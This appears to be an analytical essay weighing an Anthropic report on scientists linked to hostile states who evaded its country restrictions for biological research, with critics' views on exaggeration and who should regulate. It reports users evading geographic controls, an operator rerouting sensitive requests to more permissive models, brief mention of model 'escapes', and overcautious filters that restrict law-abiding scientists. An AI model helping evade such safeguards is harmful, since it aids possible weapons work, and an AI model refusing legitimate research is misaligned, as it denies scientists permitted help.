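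All of the scientists had got around Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries. Anthropic closed the accounts it found but withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It wrote that it did not claim the scientists intended harm. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic argued that hostile states were pursuing research with both peaceful and military uses and routinely evading the company's controls, but it did not conclude that a biological attack was imminent (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Because filters cannot reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher, Anthropic wanted to reserve the most advanced biological help for users with a verified identity and institution.

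Even that conclusion may go further than the evidence. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that all the pathogens in the cases were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Armies also study diseases to protect their troops. The false accounts and hidden connections could be signs of a secret program, or of scientists who wanted the best available tools for their careers. Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications and funding, and the country's other activities, before drawing a conclusion.

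### Who decides which research goes ahead?

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, thought many of the examples were "just basic research" with frightening names. He was more concerned that a company like Anthropic could decide for itself whether a kind of research was dangerous and then "just shut it down" (both quoted in Honigsbaum, 2026, *Regulate or die!*).

Comparing Anthropic with a biosafety committee strengthens Andersen's objection. A committee includes outsiders and can examine the laboratory, whereas Anthropic saw part of a project through a chat window and decided alone. Its newest models also restrict a wide range of biological questions, which affects scientists who have broken no rules. If readers trust those restrictions as they would a committee's decision, Anthropic is gaining legitimacy from the biosafety comparison, which it apparently did not do with its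 safety levels.

But Andersen overstated the company's power, because Anthropic can only refuse its own help and can't forbid an experiment as a biosafety committee can. After Anthropic closed the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator of the service that had supplied Claude was back within days and began sending sensitive requests to more permissive models, and the research continued. Anthropic's filters also let the venom and toxin projects proceed largely unhindered, and it closed those accounts because the users had evaded its geographic restrictions.

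Rasmussen doubted the company's motives. In a post that Honigsbaum reproduces, she wrote that "AI people want you to worry about imaginary bioweapons" to avoid scrutiny of their own products' safety, and called this an attempt to evade regulation. Heams (2026), in *L'IA, l'ingénierie du vivant et le réel prophétique*, makes a related charge based on the history of molecular biology. He describes a field that sustained itself with one unkept promise after another, from genome sequencing to synthetic biology, and argues that inspiring dreams and spreading fear are part of the same industrial strategy for attracting attention and money. The motive Heams describes is easier to believe of a company about to sell shares, but neither motive has much bearing on whether the warnings are true.

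Amodei's essay, published a few days after the misuse report, is evidence against Rasmussen's version. It lists bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but both of its reasons for slowing down concern the safety of the industry's own products. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei told every frontier developer to treat as if it had happened to them. He also acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. A company that wanted to divert attention from the escapes would be unlikely to make them half of its case for regulation. A critic could still make the different complaint that Anthropic may want regulation that suits it.

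### Honigsbaum and the charge of exaggeration

In *Regulate or die!*, the medical historian Mark Honigsbaum suggests that the alarm about superintelligent chatbots echoes the earlier alarm about gain-of-function research, and asks whether both are overblown. He admits he is in no position to judge, but gives several reasons for doubt. Designing a virus is much easier than turning it into a weapon, which takes an advanced laboratory and people willing to do dangerous experiments. Biological weapons are known to have killed very few people since the Second World War. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called AI's present effect on biosecurity risk "modest."

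The similarity between two alarms does not show whether either is justified. Honigsbaum partly accepts this, writing that the lack of a biological disaster so far does not rule one out. The alarm over gain-of-function research is also a poor example of a false alarm, because governments and scientists still disagree about whether such research has caused a catastrophe.

The point about laboratories doesn't fit Anthropic's cases, though it is a good answer to the fear that a chatbot will turn any amateur into a bioterrorist. The orthopoxvirus proposal described access to high-containment facilities, and the bird flu researcher probably had physical samples of the virus. Such people may instead lack advice and analysis. The help was modest in at least the bird flu case, where Anthropic judged that its weakest models had provided mostly clerical assistance.

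Endy was describing the risk as of September 2026, but regulation also has to allow for future models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that models are becoming useful for more of the steps in making a weapon, including solving problems in the laboratory. It wants governments to be able to detect a jump in ability before a release forces them to decide quickly who should have access. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security specialists in which 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years, though this is informed opinion and cannot replace laboratory evidence.

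The strongest reply to both Andersen and Rasmussen is that they have described a reason for public rules. If a company should not decide which virus research deserves help, someone else must, unless every model is to answer every question. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the cases and publishing them, but complained that its efforts were voluntary and that no American policy required anyone to assess such models for serious biological risks. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas made the same complaint more bluntly and wanted Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI.

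A developer could accept approval from an institutional biosafety committee as evidence that a researcher's project is legitimate, without a new agency reading scientists' chats. The decision about the experiment would be left to people who can inspect the laboratory. Scientists would lose less time to overcautious filters, and the developer would have less to judge. The arrangement would work badly for institutions whose committees the developer had no reason to trust, which might well include the military institute in the chikungunya case.
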